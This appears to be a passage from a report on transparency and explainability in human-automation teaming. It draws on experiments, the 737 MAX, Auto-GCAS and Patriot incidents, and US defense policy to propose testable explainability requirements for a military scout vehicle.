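Novices in the Minecraft experiment did better with a phrase than with a tree, so more detail is not always better. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) proposes a way to calculate how much detail to include. It studies explanations of a reward function, the rule that scores how desirable each situation is for an agent. For a robot crossing a map, the rule might give each square a value. An explanation can simplify the rule by grouping squares and showing each group in one color.

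Their method chooses the groups by solving

maximize I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

The terms have these meanings:

- X is the detailed input, such as which square of the map the robot is on.
- Y is the reward, such as the value of that square.
- Z is the simplified version that the person sees, such as the square's color.
- I(Y; Z) is informativeness, the number of bits that the color conveys about the reward. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.
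- I(X; Z) is complexity, the number of bits that the color conveys about which square it is. It stands for the effort of absorbing the explanation.
- β is the price of complexity. Raising it produces fewer, larger groups.

Suppose a map has eight squares, and the robot is equally likely to be on any of them. Two squares are worth 10, two are worth 8, two are worth 2 and two are worth 0. The last column below gives the average squared error of someone who sees a color and guesses the average value of its group.

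| Colors on the map | Complexity | Informativeness | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One color for everything | 0 bits | 0 bits | 17 |
| Two colors, for high and low values | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
| Two colors, for east and west, with the same values on each side | 1 bit | 0 bits | 17 |
| Four colors, one for each value | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Eight colors, one for each square | 3 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

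If β is 0.5, the four-color map scores 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, the highest of the five. Eight colors take more effort to read and reveal nothing more about the values. The map with high and low values removes almost all of the error but scores only 0.5, because informativeness treats mistaking a 10 for an 8 the same as mistaking it for a 0. Sanneman and colleagues therefore measured the error, which they call distortion, when they tested the idea on people.

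The researchers ran two online surveys, with 51 and 47 participants. The first used five-by-five grids, and the second used samples whose value depended on their color. Some explanations grouped items by value, while others grouped them by something irrelevant, such as their column. This let the researchers vary error separately from complexity. Participants ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index.

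The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative number in the first two columns means people understood less as the error rose.

| Task | Error and ranking score | Error and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid with gradually changing values | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23, not significant |
| Samples with gradually changing values | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24, not significant |
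| Samples with values that change in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18, not significant |

The link between error and understanding is well supported, at least for the ranking test. The link between complexity and workload is less well supported. It was reliable in only one of the four tasks, although it became significant in both surveys when the researchers combined each survey's two tasks and allowed for differences between participants.

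The path results show that placement matters too. On the grids, the colors appeared where people drew their paths, but in the samples survey, people had to look up the colors in one picture and apply them in another. Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step and lucky guesses may have weakened the result. The separate displays in the third nuclear experiment may have caused a similar problem.

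To use the method, a designer would decide how much workload is acceptable, find the level of complexity that produces it, and then choose the groups with the least error. But the surveys had no time limit and took 20 to 30 minutes on average. A pilot would presumably tolerate less complexity than someone at home, so designers would need to measure workload during the job. The researchers also knew the true reward function, which isn't always available. And a map of an agent's rewards doesn't show an operator where the agent is now or whether it has just failed.

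### Time, expertise and content

The search-and-rescue experiment comes closest to testing whether time pressure changes the value of information. Its second mission had six robot stoppages instead of two, and more victims and hazards. Awareness fell and workload rose in all four groups, but the advantage of the better-informed groups did not change reliably. Live information can therefore keep its value when people get busier, at least if it concerns a problem they have to solve. By contrast, the Minecraft builders could finish the house without the tree, so studying it took time away from a job they already knew how to do.

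This may also explain why expertise seems to reduce the benefit. Explanations slowed Paleja's experts, and the players in the cooking game, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, did not score higher with them. But these people were experts in games, not in the particular agents they worked with, much as an experienced pilot can still be a novice with a new drone. Experts might also benefit more from explanations when a robot behaves unexpectedly than when it does what they would have guessed.

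*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, a study of AI-assisted diagnosis of spacecraft faults, supports this. It reports that people performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and that the more advanced explanations were particularly effective in those cases. This fits the DARPA program's experience with harder tasks. Designers could therefore keep routine messages short and offer more detail when the agent is unsure.

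The evidence on the content of explanations is harder to interpret. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares several explanation types with 286 participants and highlights the benefits of counterfactuals. In Haag's analysis of decision aids, however, counterfactuals had an average effect close to zero. They may be more useful in a team because a person can learn from them how to get a different action from the agent, but differences between the tasks could also explain the different results.

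In the live tasks, the most useful information was what the agent was doing or why it had stopped, and people could act on it at once. It is therefore reasonable to expect a display of the agent's plan to help a crew more than a feature attribution for one of its outputs. However, none of these live experiments compared the two, so the evidence comes mostly from comparing separate studies with different agents and tasks.

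## Accidents and fielded systems

Accidents have the advantage over experiments of involving trained crews and real danger, but researchers can't rerun them with and without a piece of information. An investigation can establish that a crew's display lacked something important, but usually not that the crew would have avoided the loss if the display had included it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and had to mount them farther forward and higher on the wings. This made pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor showed the nose was too high, MCAS moved the tail stabilizer to push the nose down. It did this in the background while the pilots were flying by hand.

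In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensors triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe (2022) called the accidents a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency" in *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*. Endsley also used the aircraft as the example of transparency in the 2019 conference slides. Two months later, Endsley described what the pilots could see and what they should have seen in testimony to Congress, *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (2019).

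| Pilot's question | What the cockpit showed | What Endsley wanted it to show |
|---|---|---|
| What is the automation doing? | Nothing that identified MCAS | That MCAS was on, each time it engaged, and its effect on the stabilizer |
| Why? | Warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | The sensor readings MCAS was using, and a separate warning if they were bad |
| What will it do next? | Nothing | Its projected actions |

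Boeing sold a display of the sensor's reading as an optional upgrade, but airlines had little reason to buy it because Boeing had told them little about MCAS. The airspeed and altitude warnings were accurate, but they drew the pilots' attention to the instruments rather than the stabilizer. The Lion Air pilots worked through checklists and asked air traffic control to check their readings while the aircraft kept pitching down.

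The pilots also had no mental model of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manual and the training. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails showing that this was deliberate. Minutes of a Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training. Boeing had considered a light to indicate an MCAS failure, but later merged it with the failure light for a related system. Even a separate light might not have helped, since it would have signaled a failure rather than an activation, and in both accidents MCAS was following its program, using a false reading.

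MCAS was easier to explain than a neural network. An engineer could have explained each activation by saying that the software lowered the nose because the sensor reported a steep angle. The Lion Air pilots needed that explanation during the flight, since one produced afterward could only help other crews.

The Ethiopian crew did have some of this help. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive telling pilots to switch off the stabilizer's electric motor if this happened. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they had great difficulty moving the stabilizer by hand. They held the nose up by force for about two and a half minutes, then turned the motor back on, which reactivated MCAS. Endsley, relying on a preliminary accident report, thought they had probably lost track of their speed while struggling with the controls.

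The second crash is a strong reason not to assume a better display would have saved both aircraft. The Ethiopian pilots used the right switches and still lost control. A clear MCAS display might have let them act before the speed built up, or they might have faced the same forces a few seconds earlier.

Other changes could have prevented the accidents without showing pilots anything. Endsley points out that the version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker compared two sensors and could engage only once, whereas the 737 version relied on one sensor and engaged repeatedly. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe with several sensors and better maintenance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Boeing 737 Crashes* (2022) lists failures in the system's development, review, implementation, training and oversight. Because the crashes had so many causes, they can't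 show how much difference the display alone made.

Accidents are also a biased sample of hidden automation, because nobody holds an inquiry when electronic stability control keeps a car on the road without the driver noticing. The 737 MAX accidents therefore show that hiding automation can be disastrous when pilots may have to overrule it, but they don't show how often hiding it causes harm.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

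Warning pilots of danger doesn't guarantee that they will respond in time. Endsley cites Boeing data on accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. In 26 percent of them, the pilot responded to the ground-proximity alarm slowly, wrongly or not at all. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) therefore takes control of the aircraft. It is meant for F-16 pilots who are overloaded, disoriented or unconscious.

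Auto-GCAS rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up at five times the force of gravity when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. Engineers chose this threshold by having test pilots fly toward terrain and rate their anxiety. They wanted the system to wait until a pilot would already have pulled up, because pilots hate automation that takes over unnecessarily. Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system (*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*). Pilots told them that it did not act sooner than they would have.

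The system also shows when it is about to act. Two chevrons pointing at each other appear at the left and right of the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot. They move toward the middle as the danger grows, and the system pulls the aircraft up when they meet. This gives the pilot a chance to make the maneuver first.

A written explanation would be of little use here because the reason for the maneuver is obvious and the pilot would have no time to read it. An unconscious pilot can't use the chevrons either, so their safety depends entirely on the automation working. In that case, transparency matters only beforehand, when pilots decide whether to leave the system on.

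The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who tested the system during development tended to want them off, while those who tested it for operational use tended to want them on. The main worry was that pilots would use the chevrons to judge how close they could get to the ground. Three of the 15 thought that having Auto-GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. Koltai and colleagues acknowledged that interviews and surveys could not establish cause and effect. They proposed a simulator experiment in which only some pilots would have chevrons, to see whether those pilots flew lower.

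A larger study followed F-16 pilots after Auto-GCAS entered service. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported the first year, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarized all three years.

| Year of study | Survey responses | Interviews | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied widely, moderate at best | About 10% |
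| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

The activation rate is probably the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, since Lyons presents its rise as a sign of growing direct experience.

Pilots liked the chevrons from the first year and thought they helped make the system predictable. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the chevrons raised trust, because every pilot studied had the same basic display and there was no group without chevrons for comparison. Other developments could also have raised trust. Pilots were hearing about colleagues the system had saved, and a video of it saving a student became famous among them. Lyons identified the system's performance as the main reason for trust in the second year. Training had also improved, and by the third year engineers had a fix on the way for unnecessary activations.

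Explanations after the event seem to have mattered too. Errors early in the system's service made pilots uncertain about it, and Lyons notes that the key factors were what people blamed for the errors and what technical information they had. A pilot who learns that an odd activation came from a known fault can judge whether it is likely to happen again. The chevrons show only that the system is about to act, so they can't provide this information.

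High trust is not necessarily well calibrated. By the third year, the Air Force had incorporated the chevrons into training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives toward a target on the ground and fires at it. The chevrons may help a pilot judge when to pull out of the dive, but they may also encourage the risky flying that some test pilots feared. Trust surveys can't distinguish between these possibilities, but records of how low pilots fly could.

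### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar to find hostile aircraft and missiles, then fires missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) gives an account based on more than 35 years of work with Patriot and similar systems, much of it as an Army psychologist.

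Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. After the Tornado was lost, units began keeping their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a chance to check again before firing.

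The new arrangement contributed to the loss of the F-18. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare. But the units under the director's command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F-18 instead.

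According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The director was therefore unaware of the current mode and of what the system would do once a launcher was ready, both of which a transparent display should make obvious. A message such as "Launcher 2 will fire as soon as it is ready" would have supplied both facts. Hawley says little about what was on the screens, though, so the evidence shows more clearly that the director was unaware of these facts than that the display failed to show them.

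Even that message might not have saved the F-18, because the director believed a missile was coming and might have fired anyway. Explaining the classification could have made things worse. If the system had faithfully reported that the radar signal resembled a ballistic missile, the crew would have had another reason to believe the classification. They needed to know that the signal was interference, which the system had not detected. They would also have had very little time to read an explanation, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for people to take part in each step of the response.

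An Army board of inquiry concluded there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The crews had trusted the system, as their training and commanders encouraged them to do. Hindsight can also mislead designers. A designer who already knows about the interference can easily pick out the one fact the screen should have shown, but the crew would have had to notice it among everything else on the display.

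Hawley's diagnosis is less open to this objection than most, because Hawley had warned the Army about such automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the investigation later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war, although the only source for this remark is Hawley's recollection. The warning also concerned training, complacency and loss of awareness in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a display.

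Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence the engagement. In coactive design terms, it lacked directability. Better information would have been of limited use to operators because their main options were to let the system fire or stop it.

After the losses, the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching operators to query the system about its classifications. Such queries are close to explanation on request. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Crews still had too little training and moved to other jobs before they became proficient. An operator needs to know which question to ask and how to recognize a doubtful answer, and short courses had not produced that expertise.

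### What is known about the Minab strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 100 children. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes evidence pointing to an American Tomahawk missile. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us" (AP, 2026).

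The US military used Palantir's AI-enabled Maven Smart System in the war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes Maven as a single program in which personnel plan strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping. Public accounts don't establish what Maven showed its users about the school, but they give more detail on the underlying information. CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. An analyst had also noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

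These would be different failures. Connecting the tool to the database could have shown the analyst's note to the people choosing targets. A clearer display would have helped less with warnings that commanders had already decided to bypass. An explanation of why the site was on a target list might have cited the old record. That would have helped only if the explanation also gave the record's age and someone then checked the record.

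The causes of the strike remain in dispute. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found that over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and staffing cuts were among the causes (cited in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Until investigators publish what was on the screens, the strike is not good evidence about either transparency or explainability.

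## Transparency and explanation in military programs and policies

The program office's contract partly determines what a crew sees on its screens, and program offices have to follow defense policy. US policy texts use "transparent", "explainable", "auditable" and "traceable" close together, and often don't specify who has to understand a system or when.

### The wording of US policy

A 2016 study of autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found six barriers to human trust in autonomous systems, according to Chen's 2021 slides. One was "low observability, predictability, directability, and auditability". The first three are the requirements of coactive design, and an operator needs them during a mission. An auditable system keeps a record that people can examine afterward, so the board's phrase covers both live understanding and later review but uses separate terms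 for them.

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, reprints them. AI is traceable if "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". Ways to achieve this include transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

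The relevant personnel could be programmers, testers, generals or the crew, and the principle sets no time by which they must understand anything. It also uses "transparent" differently from the designers of crew displays. The National Academies report notes that the word can refer to an organization, a process, data, an algorithm's logic or a decision. The traceable principle mostly concerns processes and data. A contractor could document the source of every training image and how engineers tested the model, while the operator still did not know why the vehicle had stopped. NATO combines similar ideas in one of its principles for military AI, "explainability and traceability".

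Directive 3000.09 has two clauses on understanding. One covers the design of hardware and software and calls for appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant ...". What counts as appropriate depends on how much harm an unintended attack or outside interference could do. Read literally, the clause requires people, not the software, to be able to explain the technology, so an engineer's explanation might satisfy it.

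The other clause, which covers the interface, is much more specific. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they have to perform and which the system will. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The stated purpose is to help operators make informed decisions about engaging targets, so they need this information before or during an engagement.

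The interface clause is close to agent transparency but covers only part of it. A system's status and next actions belong to level 1 of the SAT model. The clause doesn't mention the system's reasons, the likely outcome or its uncertainty, so a display could comply without showing level 2 or level 3 information. Switching a function off is also a crude form of directability, since an operator may want to change a route without stopping the vehicle.

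Another part of the directive means that, in practice, a weapon must sometimes give its operator reasons. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must either end the engagement or get more input from the operator. An operator asked for input needs to know what has changed before responding, so a log that explains it the next day comes too late.

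The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and anything else that isn't a weapon system. It therefore wouldn't cover an unarmed robot that scouts ahead of a squad, even though the squad might walk into an ambush if they misread the robot's display.

The directive requires the Pentagon's research chief and its chief digital and AI officer to work together on "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles. The digital and AI officer must also issue guidance on how to define and test such requirements.

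### Changes in 2026

The newest presidential policy drops the vocabulary of explanation. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a policy that AI for national security should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not use the words "explainable", "transparent" or "traceable".

Controllability comes closest to transparency and explanation. The memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This goes further than the directive's procedures for switching functions on and off, because correcting a system can mean changing what it does. But the definition doesn't specify who does the monitoring, which could be the crew watching a display or a contractor's staff reviewing the previous day's data. Correcting a system in time requires some understanding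 of it, so the memorandum arguably implies a need for transparency, but a program office would have to infer that.

Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward a set of objectives, mainly concerns developers. The memorandum also requires a training curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. This could improve people's general knowledge, but an operator also needs to know the limits of the particular vehicle on the patrol.

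The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The Congressional Research Service (2026) had dated the latest version to January 2023. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. That article criticizes the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" and presents the update as a chance to tighten the definitions. The same revision could distinguish the people who need a live display from those who need a record, though the memorandum neither requires nor forbids this.

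Congress may add its own wording. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense bill in June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Requiring responsibility guarantees less than requiring understanding, because a commander can be legally responsible for a strike without having known what the software was about to do.

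| Text | Who has to understand or act | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles, "traceable" (2020) | Relevant personnel | Understanding of the technology, its development and its operation | Not stated |
| Directive 3000.09, design clause (2023) | Relevant personnel | Technologies and data sources they can audit and explain | Not stated |
| Directive 3000.09, interface clause (2023) | Trained operators | System status, who does what, and how to switch functions on and off | When deciding about targets |
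| Presidential memorandum, "controllability" (2026) | Not stated | Ability to monitor the system and correct it | "As needed" |
| Senate draft bill (2026) | Commanders and operators | Ability to exercise responsibility | When using force |

### Five substitutions

When a requirement doesn't specify who must understand the system or when, a contractor can deliver one kind of understanding in place of another. Public sources contain no clear case of this happening in a fielded military system. The closest examples are in research programs and in the policies themselves, and some are stronger than others.

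One possible mistake is to give reasons after the mission instead of showing status during it. DARPA's explainable AI program didn't make this mistake. It planned after-action explanations for its autonomy problem but never offered them as a live display for a crew. A program office would make the mistake if it bought the same design for a crew and assumed it covered both needs. If it did so for the unarmed scout, the squad might learn in the evening that the vehicle had stopped at noon because it mistook tall grass for a wall. But at noon the squad would have needed to know that the vehicle had stopped and that nothing was monitoring the next bend in the road.

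People can also easily mistake an explanation of one output for an account of the agent's whole plan. Military agents often combine several kinds of software. *Issues in Human-Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes one example, the IMPACT project, which joined software agents, machine learning and an automated route planner. Its hardest problem was integrating them so that the operator could deal with a single system. A contractor who explained only how the machine-learning component had classified an image would leave the choice of vehicle and route unexplained.

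There is no known fielded example of this substitution either, and DARPA guarded against it on paper. In the 2016 briefing, Gunning listed explaining individual decisions separately from conveying a system's overall strengths and weaknesses. Still, the gap between the two is large. The National Academies report describes four kinds of uncertainty that matter to a decision-maker, and they can be applied to a drone that reports a truck near a base:

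| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Would an explanation of the "truck" label cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The photo is ten minutes old | Only if it mentions the photo's age |
| Comprehension | The vehicle may be a bus | Possibly |
| Projection | The truck may turn off before it reaches the gate | No |
| Decision | Sending a robot to the gate may not stop it | No |

The agent's limits are even harder to show. The National Academies committee wanted research on displays that warn people when an AI system is near the limits of its abilities, particularly when the system can't detect this itself. An explanation of a confident mistake won't include that warning, because it covers only the factors the system used.

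A developer's tool can be mistaken for a crew's interface because both are called explainable AI. DARPA's own slides use the term broadly. Under "Explainable AI", Turek presents a tool for finding deliberately poisoned classifiers and Guided Zoom, a technique that uses explanation algorithms to correct an image classifier. Guided Zoom compares the parts of an image behind a decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. If they don't match, it can change the classifier's answer.

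Guided Zoom raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on aircraft. The gain on aircraft removes about one error in nine, which could well help a crew identify an aircraft's variant. But the technique works without showing anyone an explanation, so a contractor could add it, truthfully claim to have used explainable AI and leave the crew's screen unchanged. The slides document the shared label but no case in which DARPA or a contractor gave a crew such a tool in place of a display.

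Military researchers have more clearly treated trust as a success in itself. Barnes and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and others in which people trusted robots that were not always reliable, as long as the robots could explain their suggestions. They conclude that even an imperfect shared understanding was better than an opaque agent. The result as described doesn't support this, because trusting an unreliable robot is an improvement only if people trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong. Trust and warranted trust are easy to confuse. Barnes and colleagues confuse them here, although the same report shows they knew the difference, because it credits SAT displays with reducing both misuse and disuse.

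Turek's summary of DARPA's user studies has a similar problem. Users preferred AI that explains itself and had greater trust in systems they could advise, but this doesn't show that they became better at spotting errors. According to Lee and See, trust can come from a feeling of safety, from familiar patterns such as talking like a pilot, or from understanding the system's reasoning. A survey that asks only how much people trust a system doesn't separate these sources.

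Even the predictions in a SAT display may lead people to over-trust an unreliable agent, according to Chen's slides, which cite the 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues. The slides also describe an experiment in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, in which participants from Taiwan were more inclined to accept recommendations from an opaque agent. If a program set a minimum acceptance rate, the same display could therefore pass with one population and fail with another, so the score would be a poor measure of the display.

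The design clause of Directive 3000.09 and the traceable principle can both be read as allowing an audit record to replace operator understanding, because documentation and auditable data help to satisfy them and neither mentions operators. For weapons, the separate interface clause should prevent this. For an unarmed scout, a program office might record the system as traceable because the contractor delivered a complete log and several volumes of design documents. This concern rests on the wording of the rules, since no public source shows an office accepting such a record in place of a crew's display.

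The Patriot losses show why the difference matters. An Army board of inquiry could reconstruct the F-18 engagement afterward, but the tactical director may not have understood it at the time.

### The case for broad wording

Policymakers can reasonably defend the terms "appropriate" and "relevant personnel" in Directive 3000.09, which let each program decide what to show and when. The directive applies to guided munitions that select their own targets as well as to armed vehicles with people on board. A missile in its last seconds of flight has no crew to read a display. A single rule would be useless for some of these weapons and too weak for others.

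The best display also differs from job to job, so a policy that prescribed a single display would not suit them all. Barnes and colleagues recommend that a planning display focus on outcomes, because planners have time to compare options. Infantry need to see their robot's status at a glance. For a driverless car, Barnes and colleagues think the display should show what is coming, such as pedestrians or a traffic jam, and should avoid suggesting that the driver act immediately, because a driver who takes over at the last moment may react too slowly or make things worse.

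DARPA also recognized that different people need different explanations. One of Turek's slides maps three groups of users. Developers, including the experts who test a system, use detailed explanations to improve it. Service members and other end users need explanations that help them make decisions and that justify their actions. Policymakers and regulators need to check that patterns of decisions are defensible and comply with the rules. A timeline on the same slide runs from the first concept and prototype through acceptance testing to operation, and includes after-action and regulatory reviews.

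This map distinguishes an engineer's needs from a crew's, which critics said DARPA had confused. It is also broader than the 2016 briefing, which targeted the end user. But it still combines two needs that service members have at different times. They need help with a decision before they make it, while a justification of an action can come later. The map also has no separate category for maintenance technicians or accident investigators. Turek labels the timeline "notional", so he probably meant it to guide the research, not to serve as a basis for contracts.

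Testers, at least, need explanations that crews don't. The National Academies committee observed that people sometimes ask for an explanation to check someone's reasoning, as a teacher does with a student. A tester who asks why a robot avoided a field already knows the right answer and wants to check whether the robot reached that answer for a good reason. The same question from a soldier on patrol would usually mean that the display had left something out. Chen's slides list the differences between users and evaluators, and between operators and scientists, as open questions for interface designers.

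A good display may also require explanation methods. Barnes and colleagues point out that deep learning is opaque enough that it may need an extra layer of software to interpret its results. They cite a proposal to use explainable AI to extract the three levels of SAT information from a machine-learning system. In that case, explainability is a sensible requirement for the model even if the crew never sees an attribution.

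These arguments justify broad wording in a policy that covers hundreds of systems, but not copying that wording into a contract for one vehicle. By the time the contract is written, the program office knows who will use the vehicle, what they will be doing and how much time they will have. Under the directive, someone is also expected to turn the principles into testable requirements.

### Rewriting "the system shall be explainable"

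Suppose the contract for the unarmed scout contains only that sentence. The vehicle drives ahead of a squad, proposes routes and waits for a soldier to approve them. The table replaces the sentence with six requirements. The thresholds are invented, and a real program would have to set them based on how dangerous each kind of mistake is.

| User | Requirement | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
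| Crew | The display shows what the vehicle is doing, why, what it will do next and what it is unsure of | Questions asked during a simulated patrol, with the display on | 90% answered correctly within 5 seconds |
| Crew | The soldier can tell good routes from bad ones | Share of right proposals accepted and of wrong ones rejected | At least 85% accepted and 70% rejected |
| Crew | Reading the display leaves enough attention for the patrol | Threats spotted, compared with a display that shows only position | No more than 5 percentage points lower |
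| Maintainer | The tools trace a bad decision to its cause | Planted faults located within 30 minutes each | 16 of 20, with no more than 2 sound parts replaced |
| Maintainer | Explanations reflect how the software decided | Change the factor an explanation names and run the software again | The decision changes as the explanation predicts in 95% of cases |
| Investigator | The record shows what the vehicle sensed, decided and displayed | Staged incidents that outsiders reconstruct from the record alone | Main events and screen contents correct in 19 of 20 |

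The acceptance and rejection rates required of the crew are realistic, judging by Mercado's experiment. The basic display would fail on both, the display with reasons would narrowly miss the rejection threshold, and the display that added uncertainty would pass. Requiring both rates prevents a contractor from passing with a display that simply persuades soldiers to agree.

The comparison of threats spotted is included because better information can take up a soldier's attention, and a soldier who understands the robot perfectly but misses a gunman is worse off. The National Academies report cites a study of automated driving in which showing uncertainty helped people take over from the car but also increased their workload.

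The number of trials matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the program office wants to be 95 percent confident that soldiers reject more than 70 percent of wrong proposals. If testers present n wrong proposals, soldiers must reject at least k of them, where k is the smallest number for which

Σ C(n, i) · 0.7ⁱ · 0.3ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summing from i = k to n

The left side is the chance of seeing k or more rejections if the true rate is only 70 percent. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n proposals the soldiers reject.

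| Wrong proposals in the test | Rejections needed to pass | Chance that a display with a true rate of 80% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 (90%) | About 21% |
| 200 | 152 (76%) | About 93% |

With only 20 wrong proposals, the test would fail a good display about four times out of five, and a contractor would be right to object. With 200, the test is fair to both sides but takes much more work. The wrong proposals also have to be rare enough that soldiers don't expect them. One design would give 40 soldiers 50 proposals each, five of them wrong, for a total of 200 wrong proposals among 2,000. The calculation assumes that every response is independent, which isn't quite true when each soldier responds to five wrong proposals. The office would therefore need somewhat more soldiers or an analysis that allows for the differences between them.

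The faults planted for the maintainer should include both mechanical problems, such as mud on a sensor, and faults in the model, such as mistaking shadows for ditches. Experienced technicians might find most of the mechanical faults without an explanation, so a second group of technicians should work without the explanation tools. Otherwise the contractor could take credit for the technicians' skill. The faithfulness test is simple for the shadows. If the software attributes a detour to a ditch, the tester removes the shadow from the image and checks whether the vehicle drives straight. These tests can take days, and the tools can be as complicated as a trained technician can handle.

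The investigator's record has to survive the loss of the vehicle, so the scout should send the most important parts to another computer during the patrol. The record should include the software version, because a newer model may make a different decision from the same data. It should also include the soldier's commands and an exact copy of the display, with times for both. Public accounts of the Patriot losses and the Minab strike do not make clear what the screens showed, and without knowing this, nobody can tell whether the crew lacked a fact or overlooked it.
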